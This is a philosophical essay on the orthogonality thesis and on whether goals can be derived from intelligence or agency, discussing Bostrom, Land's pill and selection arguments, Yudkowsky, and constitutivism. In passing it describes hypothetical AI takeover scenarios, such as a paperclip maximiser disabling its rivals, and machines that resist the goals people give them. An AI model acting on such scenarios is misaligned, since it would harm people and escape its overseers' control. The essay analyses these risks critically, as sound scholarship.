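All this concerns which agents are possible, not which are likely. A carmaker could put the steering wheel in the back seat, but nobody expects one to. Likewise, people will choose how to train the first very capable machines, and hardly any engineer wants to wipe out humanity. Tarsney concludes from the thesis only that training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or dislike power. But the possibility alone is a problem for a designer who hopes to derive goals from intelligence. If two agents can satisfy the same definition and want opposite things, the designer can't use the definition to choose between their goals.

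*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that real minds never show the separation between intelligence and values that Bostrom assumes. What an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence already contains values. On this view, a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclips is highly unrealistic. The point about animals is surely right, but their needs shaped their intelligence. A designer who accepted the objection would therefore have to decide what a machine needs before its intelligence could develop, which makes intelligence look even less promising as a source of values.

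### When intelligence includes judging ends

Bostrom's definition leaves out something that many people mean by intelligence. We might hesitate to call someone brilliant if they spent their life counting sand and never asked whether it was worthwhile. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the narrow view the *instrumentality thesis* and link it to Bostrom's definition. They suggest an alternative view, that working out which goals deserve pursuit is itself a form of intelligence. A machine with this kind of intelligence could question the goals people gave it, and perhaps resist them. The researchers regard the choice between such machines and obedient ones as a question of values.

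This definition changes what the orthogonality thesis means. If judging ends well includes acting on the judgement, no highly intelligent agent has a worthless final goal, and the thesis is false by definition. If it includes only the judgement, an agent could conclude that making paperclips is worthless and go on making them, much as people go on smoking when they think they should quit. Either way, somebody has to decide what counts as judging well. If judging well means agreeing with the correct list of worthwhile goals, the definition contains the list, and the designer has to know which goals are worthwhile before using the definition to find them.

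*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) keeps the narrow sense of intelligence as the ability to optimise for a given goal, and proposes a separate layer, called wisdom, to judge whether the goal is worth optimising for. The paper rejects the idea that wisdom is only intelligence with more computing power and better data. Using separate terms is clearer and might stop people from treating a high benchmark score as a sign of good judgement. But wisdom also needs a standard for judging goals, and the paper concedes that wisdom is currently harder to measure than intelligence.

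Some philosophers think that the standard argument for AI as a threat to human existence confuses the two senses of intelligence. Its proponents expect machines to surpass people in general intelligence, which in people includes reflecting on their goals, but then use the narrow sense to conclude that such machines could have any goal. Bostrom's point that a system can be very powerful without meeting substantial standards of rationality or morality offers a reasonable answer. Using the narrow sense throughout would avoid the confusion, but proponents would then have to show that a machine's skill at finding means to its goals is enough to make it dangerous.

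### Land's pill

Nick Land thinks intelligence is worth pursuing for its own sake, and he calls the desire for it the "will-to-think". He argues for this view by changing a familiar thought experiment. In the original, somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he knows he would then kill, and he now opposes killing. Land's pill would instead make him far more intelligent. It might also change his aims, perhaps radically, but he can't work out how without taking it.

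Land thinks the choice depends on whether we trust anything more than intelligence to guide us to do the right thing. He thinks saying yes is hopeless. People who say yes have to think to defend their answer, so they rely on the intelligence they have ranked lower. If they refuse to think, they have no defence and will probably lose to people who do. Land adds that a superior mind would be better at solving any problem, so whatever people want, they should want a superior mind first. He concludes that this is what they really want.

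The conclusion does not follow. People who use arithmetic to check whether they have saved enough money don't have to want more arithmetic. Gandhi can likewise think carefully about the pill and decide against it. He also has options that Land leaves out, such as looking for a drug less likely to change his aims, or studying ethics for a few years before deciding.

He might even take the pill for the sake of his present aims. Suppose he expects to save 100 lives without it. With it, he would save 1,000 if his aims survived and cause 1,000 deaths if they were reversed. If *p* is the probability that they survive, the pill is better when

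1,000*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) > 100

which is true when *p* is above 0.55. In this sum, the value of intelligence comes entirely from the lives. Land could object that the sum relies on Gandhi's present aims, and that a cleverer Gandhi might see through them. Perhaps he would. But calling the new aims better, and not just different, requires a standard. The fact that a more intelligent mind holds them is a poor standard if equally intelligent minds can want opposite things.

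Land's argument works better against people who want to protect their values from all further thought. People's values don't settle every question in advance. Someone who cares about the welfare of persons may not know whether a computer simulation of a person counts, and can only form a view by thinking about it. This is a good reason to keep reflecting on one's values, even at the risk of changing them. But reflection matters here because it serves something the person already cares about. Also, some people who reflect on the foundations of ethics conclude that they should keep the values they have.

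### The argument from selection

Land also predicts that intelligence will win regardless of what anyone chooses. He claims that nature has only ever produced final values by exaggerating useful means, and that intelligence is the most useful means. In April 2026 one of his defenders turned this into an argument about selection. The defender grants that a paperclip maximiser is possible and that no moral truth would make it abandon its goal, but doubts that it would win a long competition.

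A machine understands its goal through its picture of the world, which changes as it learns. People know what a paperclip is well enough to buy one, but a machine that came to describe everything in terms of fundamental physics would have to keep translating "paperclip" into its new terms, which takes computation. The defender argues that a rival that pursued power more directly could avoid this computation, so competition would favour it. The defender also argues from biology that intelligence, unlike claws, helps an animal in every way of life. Humans began with urges such as a taste for status and for exploring the next valley, and with enough intelligence these led to rockets and abstract mathematics. On this view, a capable machine's goals should broaden in the same way, until more intelligence becomes the goal.

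A small handicap would take a long time to matter. Suppose a machine that values intelligence for its own sake increases its resources by 10 per cent a year. A paperclip maximiser can do the same research and gather the same resources, because both will help it make paperclips later. If translating its goal reduces its growth rate by a hundredth, its resources grow by 9.9 per cent a year. If the two machines start with equal resources, the first has only about 9.5 per cent more after a century. If the paperclip maximiser starts with twice the resources, it stays ahead for about 760 years.

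The goal could take fewer resources than this, since the machine could leave the details in storage until it was ready to make paperclips. It could also take more. Bostrom allows that an agent may discard part of its goal if storing it takes too many resources relative to the chance that it will ever matter. But a machine whose goal is more intelligence also has to translate that goal. Universal intelligence requires a reference machine and a set of rewards, and the other definitions require equally awkward choices. Competition might therefore favour a machine that grabbed resources and had no concept of intelligence.

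The two machines would also behave alike for most of the competition, because gaining knowledge and power helps with almost any goal. An observer who saw a machine improving its own intelligence could not tell whether it valued intelligence for its own sake. The defender's evidence from human history is ambiguous in the same way, since people build rockets for many reasons.

Selection also requires competitors. A machine with a foolish goal might take an early lead, disable its rivals and keep its goal from then on. Land's defender accepts that this could happen and calls it the crux, but replies that the winner would always have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for unfamiliar threats. That would take intelligence, but the winner could use its intelligence to keep pursuing its original goal, such as making paperclips.

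Even if competition favoured machines that value intelligence for its own sake, it would not follow that anyone should build them. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria also win a competition, and hospitals still try to kill them. Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), an openly polemical reply, accuses Land of turning selection into a theory of justification, on which whatever survives deserves to survive. The essay also argues that what wins depends on the environment, which people can change. For example, a company that keeps the AI models its customers trust and retrains the others selects for very different traits than a war does.

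Land's defender does not promise that the outcome would benefit humans. The winning machines might be cold, dangerous and indifferent to whether people survive. A designer could treat this as a forecast or as a warning about letting machines compete freely, but it is not a reason to want the outcome.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky's 1997 argument was more cautious, because he treated creating a superintelligence only as an interim goal, to pursue until the superintelligence could find the real one.

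His reasoning that the builders had nothing to lose leaves out the possibility that things matter because people care about them, even if nothing has a meaning that every mind would have to accept. In that case, a superintelligence that looked for a universal meaning and found none could destroy everything its builders cared about. The reasoning also assumes that a machine that found the meaning of life would act on it, which Bostrom's thesis gives us reason to doubt.

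Yudkowsky later rejected the argument and is now among the best-known defenders of the orthogonality thesis. By 2008 he was warning against assuming that other minds must share human tastes. Bostrom quotes his example of old science-fiction magazines, whose covers showed a monster from space carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists treated attractiveness as a property of the woman and probably never asked why a giant insect would notice it. The young Yudkowsky had made a similar assumption about what is right. His change of mind shows how convincing his earlier position can look to an intelligent person who has not yet tried to define its terms, though it is not itself an argument against that position.

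### Norms that come with being an agent

Some philosophers still hope to derive goals, or at least limits on goals, from the nature of agency. *Constitutivism* is the view that some norms bind every agent because following them is part of being an agent. The rules of chess are similar, in that someone who ignores them and pushes the pieces around at random isn't playing chess. But the rules of chess bind only people who have a reason to play, whereas rationality and morality are supposed to bind people whatever they want. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, explains that constitutivists must therefore show both that these norms follow from agency and that nobody can opt out of agency as one can opt out of chess.

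Constitutivists disagree about what agency involves. Christine Korsgaard argues that people make themselves who they are through their actions. J. David Velleman holds that action aims at intelligibility, which roughly means doing what makes sense to oneself. Alan Gewirth made a related argument that every agent must respect the rights of all other agents to freedom and well-being. Armstrong reports that at least one researcher has taken Gewirth's principle as a starting point for the morality of AI. If the principle held, a machine would acquire moral obligations just by becoming an agent, which would give its designer what the earlier definitions failed to provide.

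David Enoch objects that one can still ask why one should be an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein, 2015) illustrates the point with a chess player in a building that is about to collapse. Advancing the rook may be the correct chess move, but the player should leave the building. Enoch imagines a *shmagent*, which is very like an agent but lacks the aim that constitutivists attribute to all agents. If told that it can't really act without this aim, it answers that it is "perfectly happy being a shmagent". To show that it is mistaken, one would have to give it a reason to be an agent, and the norms of agency can't provide that reason. In *Shmagency Revisited*, Enoch adds that these norms may be just as arbitrary as the desires people happen to have.

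Ferrero replies that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. Every other activity falls under it, including deciding to take up chess or give it up. Someone can ask whether chess is worthwhile without playing it, but asking whether agency is worthwhile means looking for reasons, which is what agents do. A shmagent who demands a reason is therefore already an agent. A truly indifferent being would demand nothing, and if it happened to produce the words of Enoch's speech, it would pose no more of a challenge than a parrot repeating them.

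Enoch also considers someone who accepts that agency is inescapable but takes part under protest, without adopting its aims. Ferrero doubts that this is possible. People can pretend to play chess, but pretending is an intentional act, so anyone who pretends to be an agent is one.

Silverstein also defends constitutivism, but he thinks inescapability is the wrong defence. People escape agency whenever they fall asleep, and they can leave it on purpose by taking a pill. Taking the pill is an action, but that doesn't make agency inescapable, just as having to stand up inside an office to leave it doesn't make the office inescapable. His own defence is that only agents can have reasons for acting, so it makes no sense to ask what reasons a non-agent has to act. An agent can sensibly ask whether to stop being one, for instance by jumping on a grenade to save its comrades, and the norms of agency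 provide the answer.

This is a good reply to Enoch's sceptic, but it does much less to address worries about machines. Ferrero accepts that beings indifferent to the standards of agency can exist, and denies only that they can take part in a rational argument. A designer has much more reason to fear the harm a machine might do than to fear losing an argument with it. A system might lack the aim that Korsgaard or Velleman describes, and so correctly be called a shmagent, but still be extremely good at prediction and planning and do enormous harm.

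### How much such norms require

Even a machine that counted as an agent might get little guidance from these norms. Ferrero defends the claim that agency is inescapable but does not try to derive particular norms from it. Kieran Setiya has argued that the aims constitutivists find in all action are too slight to yield substantial norms. Silverstein disagrees, but he treats this objection as separate from Enoch's, so even a complete answer to Enoch's shmagent objection would not answer Setiya's.

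Suppose the machine that counts sand has Velleman's aim of doing what makes sense to itself. It understands itself as a counter of sand, so counting makes sense to it. The aim might stop it from needlessly counting the same grains twice, but gives it no reason to think that something else would be more worth doing. People may get more guidance from the same aim, because they have many concerns to fit together and live among others who expect them to make sense. But most of that guidance comes from their concerns, which the machine doesn't have.

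Constitutivists can derive more norms from agency by building more into its definition. If an agent is by definition something that respects the freedom of others, then every agent respects it, but a machine could easily fail to be an agent in that sense. Critics accuse some constitutivists of using a thin notion of agency to show that nobody can avoid being an agent, and then a richer one to derive the norms. The charge may not hold against every theory, but to avoid it a theory would need a single notion of agency that applied to any capable machine and still ruled out worthless or harmful goals. The wider definition of intelligence has the same problem, because it excludes such goals only if somebody has already built in a standard for judging them.

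Ferrero, in *Constitutivism, Moral*, gives the example of a knife, which we can judge to be a perfect specimen of its kind without having any reason to do anything with it. If somebody is using it as a weapon, we may have a conclusive reason to destroy it. Likewise, a designer with an exact definition of intelligence could identify the most intelligent machine anyone could build and still have good reason not to build it.

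Constitutivism may therefore give more guidance to the designer than to the machine. The designer asks for reasons and so is bound by whatever norms come with agency. If Gewirth was right about those norms, they forbid the designer to build a machine that would violate other people's freedom and well-being, however intelligent it was. These norms might not apply to the machine at all.
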